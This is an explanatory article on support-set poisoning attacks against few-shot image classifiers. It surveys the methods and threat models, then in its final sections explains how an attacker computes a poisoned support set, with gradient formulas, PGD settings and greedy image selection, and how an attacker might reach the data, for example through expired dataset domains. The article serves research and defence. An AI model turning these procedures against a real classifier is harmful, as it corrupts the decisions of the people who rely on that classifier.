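# Support-set poisoning attacks on few-shot classifiers

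## What is a few-shot classifier, and how does it use a support set?

A few-shot classifier is a machine-learning model that learns to distinguish new classes using a handful of labelled examples, which its user supplies after the model's main training. These examples, usually images, make up the support set. In support-set poisoning, an attacker slightly alters some of those images so that the classifier built from them mislabels other, unaltered images. Few-shot classifiers are attractive where labelled data are scarce or expensive. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022) mentions glaucoma diagnosis and the identification of skin diseases as examples.

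Unlike a few-shot classifier, an ordinary image classifier has a list of classes that its developers fix before training. They collect hundreds or thousands of labelled images for each class, train a neural network on them through many small adjustments to its weights, and then freeze the weights. The network has one output per class, so it gives a photograph of something outside the list one of the listed labels anyway. Adding a class means collecting more images and training again. If there are only five images of the new class, the network overfits, memorising those images and learning little about what the class looks like in general. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, give overfitting as the reason why simple retraining fails.

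A few-shot classifier does most of its learning beforehand, on plentiful images of other classes. A new task then needs only a support set, which contains K labelled examples of each of N classes. This is called an N-way K-shot task, so a 5-way 5-shot task has 25 support images. The classifier must then sort a second group of images, the query set, into the N classes. A support set and its query set together form an episode. Random guessing gets 1/N of the queries right on average, or 20% in a 5-way task.

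"Training" is ambiguous here because learning happens at two levels. Meta-training is the long first phase, when the model learns from many episodes. Meta-test is the later use of the model on new tasks, whose classes did not appear in meta-training.

### One episode, from meta-training to meta-test

*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced training in episodes, based on the principle that "test and train conditions must match". If a model will have to learn from five images per class, it should be trained on tasks that also provide five images per class.

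Suppose researchers split a dataset of 100 classes into 64 for meta-training, 16 for checking progress and 20 for meta-test. To make a 5-way 5-shot training episode, a program picks five of the 64 classes at random. From each it draws five images for the support set and, say, fifteen others for the query set, which gives 25 support images and 75 queries. The model builds a classifier from the 25 and predicts labels for the 75. The program compares these predictions with the true labels to compute a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse, and adjusts the model's weights in the direction that reduces it. It then discards the five-class classifier and picks five classes at random again for the next episode.

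There are about 7.6 million ways to pick five classes out of 64, and "class 3" means something different in almost every episode. Memorising what class 3 looks like therefore doesn't help the model. It has to learn how to turn any support set into a working classifier, a skill that carries over from one episode to the next.

At meta-test, the five classes come from the 20 that the model has never seen. The model again receives 25 labelled images and builds a classifier, but this time the weights are not updated afterwards. Researchers repeat this over several hundred random episodes and report the average accuracy on the queries. Snell and colleagues reached 68.2% in the 5-way 5-shot case and 49.4% with a single support image per class. They departed from the matching principle by training on 20-way or 30-way episodes, because harder training gave better results on 5-way tests.

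### Four ways to turn a support set into a classifier

Oldewage and colleagues write few-shot classifiers of every kind in one form:

prediction = f(x; g(S))

S is the support set and x is a query image. The adaptation procedure g converts S into parameters for the task, and the classifier f uses those parameters to label x. *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls the part that adapts the "meta learner" and the classifier it produces the "adapted learner". In the early methods, information about the new classes comes only through S, and the methods differ in what g does with S.

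Metric methods compare images by distance. Prototypical Networks are the simplest example. A feature extractor, the network that turns an image into a vector of numbers called its features, maps each image x to a vector φ(x). The prototype of class n is the average feature vector of its K support images:

cₙ = (1/K) Σ φ(x), summed over the K support images x of class n

A query gets the label of the nearest prototype, that is, of the class n for which ‖φ(x) − cₙ‖² is smallest. To turn distances into probabilities, the method uses

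p(class n | x) = exp(−‖φ(x) − cₙ‖²) / Σₘ exp(−‖φ(x) − cₘ‖²), summed over all N classes m

The average is a natural choice because it minimizes the total squared distance to the class's examples. Snell and colleagues show that expanding the squared distance gives a linear classifier with weights 2cₙ and bias −‖cₙ‖² for class n. Five images fully determine these weights, each supplying a fifth of the prototype, whereas a conventional network learns its last-layer weights for a class from thousands of images.

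The formula also shows that predictions depend on which classes are in the episode. Suppose a query lies at squared distance 2 from its own class's prototype and at squared distances 3 and 6 from two others. The classifier gives the correct class a probability of 72%. If the class at distance 3 is replaced with one at distance 1, that probability falls to 27% and the classifier mislabels the query, even though neither the query nor its own class's prototype has changed. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2021) identifies this dependence as a difference from conventional classifiers. Predicting how well a few-shot classifier will recognize a class therefore requires considering the other classes that might appear with it.

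Other metric methods learn the comparison itself. *Learning to Compare* (Sung, Yang and colleagues, 2017) presents RelationNet, which adds up the features of a class's support images, stacks them with the query's features, and passes both to a small second network. This network outputs a relation score between 0 and 1 for each class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. During meta-training, the target score is 1 for the query's true class and 0 for the rest.

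Feature extractors tend to pick out the kinds of objects that appeared in meta-training, a weakness that the Cross-Attention Network addresses. *Cross Attention Network for Few-shot Classification* (Hou, Chang and colleagues, 2019) shows photographs from the unseen class "curtain" in which the features respond to a person or a chair instead. The network first averages the feature maps of each class's support images, which record where in the picture each feature occurs. It then compares every position in the class's map with every position in the query's and gives more weight to the regions that correspond, so a class's representation differs slightly for each query. Finally, it chooses the nearest class by cosine distance.

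MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, leaves distances aside and simply trains the network a little further on the support set. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, write one such step as

θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ; S)

where θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss on the support set and α for the step size. The adapted weights θ′ then label the queries, so g is one or a few steps of gradient descent. Meta-training looks for a starting point θ from which those few steps lead somewhere good: it minimises the loss of θ′ on the query set, summed over many episodes. That requires differentiating through the gradient step itself, which is expensive. Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Dataset*, kept running out of memory with the full method and fell back on an approximation that ignores the inner gradients.

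*A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues, 2017) presents the Simple Neural Attentive Learner (SNAIL), which has no separate adaptation step. SNAIL reads the support set's NK image-label pairs as a sequence in random order, followed by one unlabeled query. Convolutions along the sequence combine information from earlier items, and attention layers pick out particular ones. The output at the last position is the prediction. The weights don't change between tasks, and the support set acts much as the parameters would in another design.

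In the fourth family, one network generates parameters for another. Requeima, Gordon and colleagues (2019) introduced CNAPs in *Fast and Flexible Multi-Task Classification Using Conditional Neural Adaptive Processes* as a compromise between adapting only the last layer, which is too rigid for very different tasks, and adapting everything, which is slow and overfits. They trained its feature extractor on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then froze it. An adaptation network condenses the support set into a summary of the task and outputs two numbers for each feature map in the extractor, one to scale it and one to shift it. These numbers amount to fewer than 0.7% of the model's parameters. Another network uses each class's support features to generate that class's weights in the final layer. Adapting to a new task takes a single pass through the networks, without gradient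 descent.

Bateni, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Few-Shot Visual Classification*, found that the generated final layer was unnecessary. Their Simple CNAPs keeps the adapted features but goes back to class averages, with a distance that allows for how spread out each class is:

dₙ(x) = ½ (φ(x) − cₙ)ᵀ Mₙ⁻¹ (φ(x) − cₙ)

Mₙ is an estimate of the covariance of class n, meaning how much its features vary and in which directions. Five images are far too few to estimate this matrix in hundreds of dimensions, so the method takes a weighted average of the class's own covariance and that of the whole support set, then adds a small constant to the diagonal. The class's own covariance has weight K/(K+1), which is five sixths at K = 5. The change removed 788,485 parameters and improved accuracy by up to 6.1%. It also means that a support image affects the outcome in several ways, because it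 helps set the feature scaling, the class average and the covariance.

### Few-shot classifiers in 2025 and 2026

The first studies of support-set poisoning attacked these methods, which date from 2017 to 2019 and are now outdated as few-shot classifiers. Even at the time, the rankings among them were fragile. Sung and colleagues report that Prototypical Networks drop from 49.4% to 46.1% on the one-shot test if they are trained on 5-way episodes instead of 30-way ones. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes the older literature as showing that feature quality matters more than the adaptation algorithm.

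Few-shot classifiers today usually start from a large pretrained model, most often CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce matching vectors for a picture and its caption. CLIP can label images without a support set by comparing an image's features with those of each class name, but a support set improves the results. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes adapters as a dominant line of research, in which the large model stays frozen and only a small added module learns from the support images. Some variants need no training on the task. According to *LE-GDA* (2026), Tip-Adapter stores the support examples in a cache for later comparison, while Proto-Adapter keeps one average, or prototype, per class. Prompt learning, another common approach, tunes the text input and leaves the image encoder unchanged. Other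 work, such as *Adapting Multimodal Foundation Models for Few-Shot Learning* (2025), adapts the image encoder itself.

CLIP methods still fit the form f(x; g(S)), but most also use information from the class names, in addition to the support images, by keeping the text-based classifier as a starting point or as a term in the final score.

### The datasets

Four datasets recur in this research.

- miniImageNet, which Vinyals and colleagues cut from ImageNet, has 60,000 small colour images in 100 classes, and its usual split is the 64/16/20 one above.
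- CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, so its classes resemble one another closely.
- Omniglot holds 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people, and most methods had nearly solved it by 2019.
- Meta-Dataset combines ten image datasets, to which later work added three, and its episodes vary in N and K, with support sets of up to 500 images.

### Small changes that fool a network

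An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an image x, small enough to escape notice, that makes a network mislabel x + δ. The attacker changes each colour value of each pixel by at most a chosen limit ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.03 allows a shift of about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in a standard image.

The standard way to find δ is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker starts from a random δ within the limit and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells which way each pixel should move to make the prediction worse. Every pixel then takes a step of size η in that direction, and the attacker cuts back whatever exceeds the limit:

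δ ← clip(δ + η · sign(∇L(x + δ, y)), −ε, ε)

Here y is the true label, and the attacker repeats the update, also keeping pixel values within their valid range. The loop works on both support images and queries. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied the loop on single test images and fixed classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several images, and the final losses for a given image were all close together. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

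## What does the support set give an attacker that an ordinary classifier does not?

Oldewage and colleagues distinguish two attacks on few-shot classifiers by where the perturbation δ enters f(x; g(S)). In a query attack, the classifier has already adapted to its task and the attacker alters one test image, looking for the δ that maximizes

L(f(x + δ; g(S)), y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In support-set poisoning, the attacker alters the support images instead, looking for the δ that maximizes

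L(f(x; g(S + δ)), y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ contains a separate perturbation for each altered support image, and the loss covers a whole set of queries.

An ordinary classifier is also open to query attacks, but it has no support set, so an attacker who wants to cause lasting errors has to tamper with its main training data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers on this older problem, called data poisoning. The table compares this kind of poisoning with the two attacks on few-shot classifiers.

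| | Query attack | Classical data poisoning | Support-set poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | One test image | Part of a large training set | Some or all support images |
| When | At test time, after adaptation | Before the main training | After meta-training, before the model adapts to the task |
| Later predictions affected | One | From a few chosen images to everything the model classifies | Every query in the task, or every query of the attacked class |
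| Must the attacker touch test inputs? | Yes | No, except to set off a hidden trigger | No, except to set off a hidden trigger |

An attacker who alters query images needs access again for every new image. A poisoned support set keeps causing errors until the user replaces it, but only in tasks that use it, whereas a poisoned pretrained model passes its errors on to everyone who downloads it.

The support set lets an attacker change what a classifier learns after it has been deployed. This is unusual for poisoning, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology places in the training stage in its classification of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025), with attacks on test inputs in the deployment stage. Auditing the original training data and testing the finished model would not reveal support-set poisoning, because the harmful images arrive later, from the user. Microsoft's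 chatbot Tay also learned from its users and picked up offensive statements from them, and Cinà and colleagues count it among the real cases of poisoning.

### The weight of one support image

Suppose each image's features are a single number. A query and its own class's prototype both lie at 0, and the nearest rival prototype lies at 4. The classifier mislabels the query once its own class's prototype is more than 4 away. With K = 5, that prototype is the average of five support images, so the attacker can shift all five by more than 4 each in the same direction, two by more than 10 each, or one by more than 20. If the prototype were the average of 500 images, an attacker changing only one would have to shift it by more than 2,000.

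Shifting the features of T of the K images by the same amount Δ moves the prototype by TΔ/K. The limit ε on pixel changes also limits Δ. If Δ can be at most 6, the attacker needs to shift four of the five images, or 334 of the 500. Before rounding up to whole images, the required share is about two thirds in both cases. A class average over five images is therefore no more fragile than one over 500 if the attacker controls the same share of each, but the attacker has to reach far fewer images.

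Most queries lie some distance from their prototype, and those near a boundary are easier to get misclassified. A query at 1.5 is 1.5 from its own prototype and 2.5 from the rival. The attacker only has to move the query's own prototype from 0 to just below −1, either by shifting all five images by a little over 1 each or by shifting one image by a little over 5.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of altering one support image on MAML, which uses gradient steps instead of averages. In a 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet task, their attack tried each of the 25 support images, changing its pixels by at most 8 of 256 brightness levels, and kept the most damaging one. Altering that image, 4% of the support set, cut average accuracy from 63.3% to 48.2% with one gradient step of adaptation. Random noise of the same size on a randomly chosen image left accuracy at 63.0%, so the loss came from the altered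 image's content.

Poisoning a large training set can take a much smaller share of the data than poisoning a support set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, cite attacks that succeed with as little as 0.001% of the data. That is still 4,000 images in a collection of 400 million, and such attacks usually cause errors on chosen targets or on images that carry a trigger. Making a deep network fail in general is harder. Cinà and colleagues found that attacks which did this by slightly changing correctly labelled images assumed control of a large part of the training set, which they thought unrealistic for many applications. Controlling a large part of the training set for a class is much less demanding when that set is five pictures.

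### A known rule and too few examples to check

An attacker also benefits from knowing how the poisoned data will be used. In classical poisoning, each candidate set of altered images leads to a different trained network. Cinà and colleagues write this as two nested problems, in which the attacker chooses the alterations δ to maximize the loss of a model whose weights θ* result from training on the poisoned data. Solving them exactly would require retraining the model every time δ changes. For deep networks, this takes so much computation and memory that researchers use approximations. The attacker also may not know the random starting weights, so MetaPoison, one of the attacks in the survey, optimizes against several networks at once.

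In few-shot classification, the inner training problem reduces to one application of the rule g, such as averaging features or taking a few gradient steps. Meta-training fixes this rule for all later tasks, so an attacker with a copy of the model can test a poisoned support set before the user sees it. The rule is usually differentiable, because meta-training sends gradients through it. The attacker can use the same gradients to see how each pixel of a support image affects errors on queries.

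The small number of examples also makes poisoned ones harder to detect. One common defence is to look for training examples that differ from the rest. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the attacker moves one image to 20 and leaves the other four at 0. The mean is then 4 and the standard deviation about 8.9, so the altered image is 1.8 standard deviations from the mean. Moving it further doesn't make it easier to detect by this measure, because the standard deviation grows too. Among five values, none can be more than 1.8 standard deviations from their mean. A rule that flags anything beyond three standard deviations needs at least 11 values before it can flag a single outlier. Comparing each image with the median would expose this one, but no comparison within the class works if the attacker has moved all five images together.

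Other checks need data that the user of a few-shot classifier often lacks. NIST describes a method that removes a training example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy, and notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually catches attacks that cause general failure. Both require trustworthy labelled images to measure accuracy, and someone with hundreds of those would have less need for a few-shot classifier. Tan and colleagues argue that defences for conventional networks fail for few-shot classifiers because there is too little data. Looking at the images can't replace these checks, because the perturbations are small and the labels are correct.

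### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Threat models differ across studies of support-set poisoning and of defences against it, so a success rate or guarantee from one study often doesn't apply to another. Two of the studies in the table below concern defences with provable guarantees: *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) and *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025).

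| Study | What the attacker wants | Which support images the attacker can alter | Limit on each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | General failure, or failure on one class | A small number, such as 1, 2, 5 or 10 of 25 | Small pixel changes |
| Tan and colleagues | Failure on one class, whichever other classes appear | All K images of the attacked class | Small pixel changes |
| Oldewage and colleagues | General failure | A fraction of the whole set, 20% in the main experiment | Small pixel changes |
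| Wang and colleagues | Any chosen prediction for a test image | T in total, or T in every class | None; labels can change too |
| Lai and colleagues | As many wrong predictions as possible | T in total | None in the basic version; labels can change too |

To interpret T, a reader must know whether it limits the number of altered images in total or per class. In a 5-way 5-shot task, T = 2 lets an attacker alter two of the 25 images if the limit is a total, and ten if it is per class. The two studies of provable guarantees give the attacker more freedom than the other three because a guarantee against arbitrary changes also covers small ones.

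The goals in the table fall into two categories from computer security, integrity and availability. Here, an integrity attack causes chosen errors, such as failure on one class, and an availability attack makes the classifier generally useless. Papers use the terms differently. Oldewage and colleagues call their attack an availability attack, and Xu and colleagues call the same goal denial of service. Tan and colleagues use "integrity attack" when all queries of one class fail. That case is hard to place under the definitions of Cinà and colleagues, in which an integrity attack leaves normal operation intact and an availability attack denies service to legitimate users. If a five-class classifier never recognizes one class, it works normally for people interested in the other four but is useless to anyone who needs the fifth.

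An attack that makes a classifier fail on one class is harder to notice than one that causes a general failure. Suppose a classifier gets 70% of queries right in each of five classes. If an attack brings one class down to zero and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls to 56%. Some miniImageNet episodes are that much harder than others even without an attack. A general failure that brings accuracy down to 20% would be obvious to anyone with labelled test images.

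All five studies consider a white-box attacker, who knows the model's weights and how it adapts. NIST calls this a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. The assumption has become easier to meet for few-shot classifiers because many now use a public feature extractor, such as CLIP, that the attacker can also download. But the attacker may not know which extractor and adaptation method the user chose, and the effect of an attack can depend heavily on both.

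An attacker with white-box access to the model still may not have the test images it will later classify. Xu and colleagues regard knowledge of those images as unrealistic, so their attack instead maximizes the loss on the clean support images and relies on the damage carrying over to the test images. Oldewage and colleagues give the attacker a separate set of labelled images from the same classes. An attacker may also not know which other classes the user will choose, so Tan and colleagues draw new ones at every optimization step.

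### Is this only data poisoning under another name?

Support-set poisoning is a form of data poisoning, and Oldewage and colleagues call it that. It fits what the survey by Cinà and colleagues calls the fine-tuning setting, in which the victim uses outside data to train only a classifier on top of an unchanged, pretrained feature extractor. Averaging five feature vectors per class is a particularly simple way to train that classifier.

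Attacks on that setting also predate the name. PoisonFrog alters a training image x until its features resemble those of a chosen test image z, by minimizing ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖² while keeping δ small. The classifier then tends to give z the label of x. Wang and colleagues present this method as an attack on few-shot classification. PoisonFrog targets one test image that the attacker has, whereas the attacks by Xu, Tan, Oldewage and their respective colleagues must work on images the attacker has never seen.

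Classical poisoning can also affect unseen images. In subpopulation poisoning, the attacker makes a model fail on a group of similar inputs, and according to NIST, the number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to the size of the group. This is consistent with the arithmetic for prototypes, where the share of altered images determines the outcome. For a class with five training images, any share is at most five images, however many queries the classifier later receives.

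The objection is therefore right that support-set poisoning is not a separate kind of attack, but its practical conditions differ enough to justify studying it separately. The attacker needs fewer images and can calculate their effect with little computation. The user also has to get the data right again for every new task, while the developers of an ordinary classifier can spend months checking one training set.

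### Can an attacker reach the support set?

A stronger objection is that someone who needs only 25 images can choose them carefully. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker may be unable to poison a small support set from a trusted source. The objection is strongest for some of the applications that motivate this research. A hospital building a classifier for a rare skin disease would probably use photographs taken in its own clinic and diagnosed by its own doctors, so an outsider would first have to break into its records.

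Tan and colleagues call their scenario "highly realistic" because a victim could unknowingly draw the poisoned images once the attacker has inserted them, but this doesn't explain how the attacker inserts them. Lai and colleagues argue that people often gather data for adapting models like CLIP from diverse and possibly untrustworthy sources. This is plausible, but they assume it without measuring how common it is.

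Downloading images from the web is the route with the best evidence. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with labels or captions, and each user downloads the pictures themselves. Carlini and colleagues found that some of the addresses belonged to expired domains. Anyone who buys such a domain can change the pictures that later users download, while the labels stay the same. In 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets. Three of the ten were collections of faces labeled with people's names, which is very close to what a few-shot face classifier needs. The researchers knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

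These percentages were large enough to threaten the training of large models, but they give an attacker poor odds of poisoning any particular support set. If an attacker controls 0.79% of a dataset and a user picks five images at random, the chance that at least one is the attacker's is about 4%. The odds are better for rare classes, where few-shot classifiers are most useful. If only 20 images of a class are available and the attacker controls four, a random choice of five has a 72% chance of including at least one of the attacker's images, but only a 3% chance of including three or more. Carlini and colleagues also point out that an attacker can choose domains by the labels of the images they host, and so can concentrate on one class.

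They recommend that datasets publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of each file, so that users can detect a changed picture. Six of the ten datasets adopted the idea. However, the check also rejects images that someone has harmlessly resized or compressed again. It also requires a record of the original file, which a user who finds five pictures through a search engine does not have.

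Enrolment gives an attacker more complete control over fewer classes. Wang and colleagues mention biometric security among the uses of few-shot classification. In a face recognition system where employees upload photographs of themselves, each person supplies all K images of one class. Someone who uploads altered photographs can move their prototype far from their real face. A classifier that always picks the nearest prototype would then misidentify that person as a colleague. A system that also rejects faces too far from every prototype might turn them away. If the system takes the enrolment photographs with its own camera, the person cannot edit the pixels.

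This attacker controls only one class, so making the system misidentify somebody else is harder. Xu and colleagues tested such indirect attacks, altering images of one class to cause errors on another. The attacks worked on SNAIL, and on MAML when it took a single gradient step, but had hardly any effect on Prototypical Networks. Each prototype is an average over one class only, so altering a photograph of one person does not change anyone else's prototype. Enrolment is therefore a greater risk in methods where every support image influences every class.

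The remaining possibility is an intruder or insider who can edit the files after the user has collected them. This comes closest to the attacker in Tan and colleagues' study, who replaces all the support images of a class. Such an attacker could also swap the labels or substitute pictures of something else, without computing any perturbation. Small perturbations have an advantage over these simpler attacks only if a person or program will inspect the images before the classifier learns from them.

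## How is a poisoned support set computed?

An attacker computes a poisoned support set by simulating adaptation on a copy of the classifier. The attacker slightly alters the support images, adapts the copy to them, measures the copy's loss on clean queries, and uses the gradient of that loss to alter the images again. Oldewage and colleagues repeated this loop 100 times in most of their experiments.

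### The optimization problem

Let δᵢ be the perturbation of support image xᵢ, and let ψ = g(S + δ) be the parameters that the classifier derives from the poisoned support set. The attacker wants to

maximize J(δ) = Σ L(f(x; ψ), y), summed over the clean queries (x, y)

with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε for every image and at most T of the perturbations different from zero.

Meta-training has the same nested structure as the attack. *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data* (Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun, 2021) describes it as an inner problem that fits the classifier to a support set and an outer problem that adjusts the shared weights to lower the loss on queries. The attacker keeps the inner problem but freezes the shared weights and changes the support images to raise the query loss.

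Gradient methods may not find the most damaging δ, because J can have many local maxima. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore only an upper limit on the accuracy under the strongest attack, and a failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is safe.

The attacker must also find a substitute for the unknown queries and, if T is smaller than the support set, decide which images to alter.

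### Differentiating through the learner

To improve δᵢ, the attacker needs to know how each pixel of support image i affects the loss on the queries. The pixels affect the parameters, and the parameters affect the loss, so the chain rule gives

∂J/∂δᵢ = (∂ψ/∂δᵢ)ᵀ · ∂J/∂ψ

The first factor describes how the classifier's parameters change with the training data, and computing it requires differentiating through the adaptation procedure g. The second is the ordinary gradient of a loss with respect to those parameters.

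For Prototypical Networks, ψ is the set of prototypes, and both factors are simple. Let pₙ be the probability that the classifier gives to class n for a query x, and let 1ₙ be 1 if n is the query's true class and 0 otherwise. Then

∂L/∂cₙ = 2(1ₙ − pₙ)(cₙ − φ(x))

∂cₙ/∂δᵢ = (1/K) · ∂φ(xᵢ + δᵢ)/∂δᵢ, if image i belongs to class n, and 0 otherwise

To raise the loss, the attacker moves the true class's prototype away from the query and the wrong prototypes towards it. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the query is at 1.5, its own prototype at 0 and a rival at 4. The squared distances are 2.25 and 6.25, so the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 98.2%. The gradient with respect to the correct prototype is 2 × 0.018 × (0 − 1.5), or about −0.054, so the loss grows as the prototype moves left, away from the query. The gradient for each of the five support images is a fifth of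 that. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so small values don't slow it down. However, a query that the classifier labels correctly with near certainty adds almost nothing to the gradient summed over all queries, so the direction of the attack depends mostly on borderline queries and those that the classifier already mislabels.

The calculation is harder for MAML, because its adaptation procedure already contains a gradient. With one adaptation step, θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ; S + δ), and the chain rule becomes

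∂J/∂δᵢ = −α · (∂²L(θ; S + δ)/∂θ ∂δᵢ)ᵀ · ∇J(θ′)

The middle term contains second derivatives, which describe how changing a pixel changes the direction in which the network's weights will move. The attacker wants pixel changes that make this direction harmful. An 84 × 84 miniImageNet picture has 21,168 colour values, so for a network with 100,000 weights, the full term would be a matrix with about 2.1 billion entries for each support image. The attacker can avoid building this matrix by taking the dot product of the weight gradient and the fixed vector ∇J(θ′), which gives a single number, and differentiating that number with respect to the pixels. Finn and colleagues, who face a similar "gradient through a gradient" in meta-training, note that this takes an additional backward pass, which standard software supports. If MAML takes several adaptation steps, the attacker must go back through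 all of them, storing the intermediate results or recomputing them.

An attacker targeting one-step MAML can't use the approximation that reduces the computation in meta-training by leaving out the second derivatives. The starting weights θ don't depend on the support images, so the gradient of the query loss with respect to the pixels comes entirely from the second-derivative term and is exactly zero without it.

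Xu and colleagues attacked MAML, SNAIL and Prototypical Networks, and needed higher-order derivatives only for MAML. SNAIL processes the support images and the query in one pass, so ordinary backpropagation gives the gradient of the prediction with respect to every support pixel. In CNAPs and Simple CNAPs, a support image affects the result through several routes, and the attacker's gradient is the sum over them.

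The chain rule also applies to R2D2 and MetaOptNet, which adapt by solving an optimization problem exactly. As Agarwal and colleagues describe them, R2D2 fits its last layer by ridge regression using a closed formula, and MetaOptNet uses a solver designed to be differentiable.

### Finding a substitute for the unknown queries

The attacker can't compute J without the queries that the user will later submit. Xu and colleagues replace them with images that the attacker already has, the clean support images. Their attack, MetaAttacker, maximizes

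Σ L(f(x; g(S + δ)), y), summed over the clean support images (x, y) in S

The classifier learns from the poisoned versions of the support images and then labels the originals, so an attacker needs no data beyond the support set. The originals are a plausible substitute for the queries because they come from the same classes. But a 5-way 1-shot task has only five images on which to measure the loss, and δ may overfit to them. Xu and colleagues' results on MAML, described earlier, show that much of the damage carries over to new images when K = 5.

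Oldewage and colleagues instead assume that the attacker has additional labelled images from the task's classes. They call these the seed query set and their attack Adversarial Support Poisoning, or ASP. In each round, the attack

1. adapts the classifier to the current poisoned support set,
2. computes the loss over the whole seed query set,
3. sends the gradient back through f and g to all the altered images at once, and
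4. changes every altered image by a small step, within the limit ε.

The attack optimizes all the perturbations for the same loss, so it can adjust each image's perturbation to work with the others. Oldewage and colleagues call the result a "colluding" set. The perturbations can overfit the seed queries. In ImageNet tasks, accuracy fell to 1.5% on the seed queries but only to 14.8% on new ones, so the researchers measured success on separate query sets.

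Both of these attacks take the task's classes as given. Tan, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering*, want one class to fail in tasks that the attacker hasn't seen. They fix the K support images of the attacked class a and treat everything else as random:

maximize the average of L(f(x; g((Sₐ + δ) ∪ S′)), a)

Here Sₐ contains the attacked class's support images, S′ contains those of the other N − 1 classes, and x is a clean query from class a. At every optimization step, the attack draws new classes, new support images for them, and new queries for all N classes. It builds a classifier from this episode, updates only the K perturbations in δ, and then discards the classifier and the newly drawn data. Although the queries come from all N classes, the researchers judge the attack only by its effect on class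 a.

This procedure resembles meta-training, except that the images change instead of the weights. The gradient from a single episode is noisy, but the rival classes change from step to step, so a perturbation that works against only one set of them tends to lose its advantage. The attack therefore favours perturbations that work against many combinations. It also needs much more data than the other attacks. The attacker must have labelled images of class a, beyond the K to be altered, and of many classes that might appear beside it. A public dataset can provide these for common objects, but for a rare disease or a company's own products, the attacker may have little more data than the user does.

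Later work on other kinds of adaptation uses similar sampling. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) attacks models that keep adapting to the images they receive in use. In each iteration, it randomly divides the attacker's data into images that the model should misclassify, images that carry the perturbations, and unmodified images on which the model should still work normally. It combines the gradients from several divisions before updating the perturbations, which makes each update less noisy.

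### Choosing which images to alter

If the attacker may alter only T of the NK support images, they must search for which images to alter as well as how to alter them. There are 53,130 ways to choose five images out of 25, and about 3.3 million ways to choose ten. Trying them all would require a separate PGD run for each combination.

Xu and colleagues use a greedy search, which finds the image whose alteration raises the loss most, keeps it, and repeats until it has T images. This takes 25 + 24 + 23 + 22 + 21 = 115 trials for T = 5 and 205 for T = 10. The search can miss two images that do little damage separately but a lot together, because it would pass over both in the first round. Its results, like those of the gradient steps, are therefore a lower bound on the damage an attacker can do.

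The other two groups avoid this search. Tan and colleagues alter all K images of the attacked class, which in a 5-way 5-shot task means five of the 25. In a later extension, they also tried altering only one of the five, which made the attack less successful. Oldewage and colleagues alter a fixed share of the images in every class, 20% in their main experiment. In the same 5-way 5-shot task, that would also be five images, but one from each class. They chose a share because Meta-Dataset's support sets can contain 500 images, and they thought an attacker was unlikely to be able to change them all.

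Greedy search can also lower accuracy without altering any image. Agarwal and colleagues used it to look for the worst support set of real photographs. Their algorithm starts with a random image for each class. It tries every available replacement for the first image, keeps the one that gives the lowest accuracy on labelled test images, and moves on to the next class. In a 5-way 1-shot task, MetaOptNet's accuracy began at 73.5%. It fell to 53.8% after the search replaced the snail image, to 37% after it replaced the red pepper image, and to 2.9% after it had gone through all five classes.

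With 400 candidates per class, one pass through the five classes takes 2,000 trials. Each trial involves only adapting the classifier and measuring its accuracy, so the method needs no gradients and would work on a model with secret weights if the attacker could query it often enough. The attacker does need many photographs to choose from and control over which ones the user receives. Agarwal and colleagues present their results as a reliability problem that exists even without an attacker, but a malicious supplier of images could use the same search to find a harmful support set that contains no altered pixels to detect.

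### Turning gradients into pixel changes

All three groups use the PGD loop described earlier, with varying settings. Unlike in an attack on an ordinary classifier, every gradient comes from a classifier rebuilt on the latest version of the support set. In their main experiment, Oldewage and colleagues allow each colour value to change by up to 5% of its range, or about 13 of 256 brightness levels, and set the step size η to 3% of that limit. Over 100 steps, a pixel could move a total of three times the limit, enough to cross from one extreme of the allowed range to the other and partly back.

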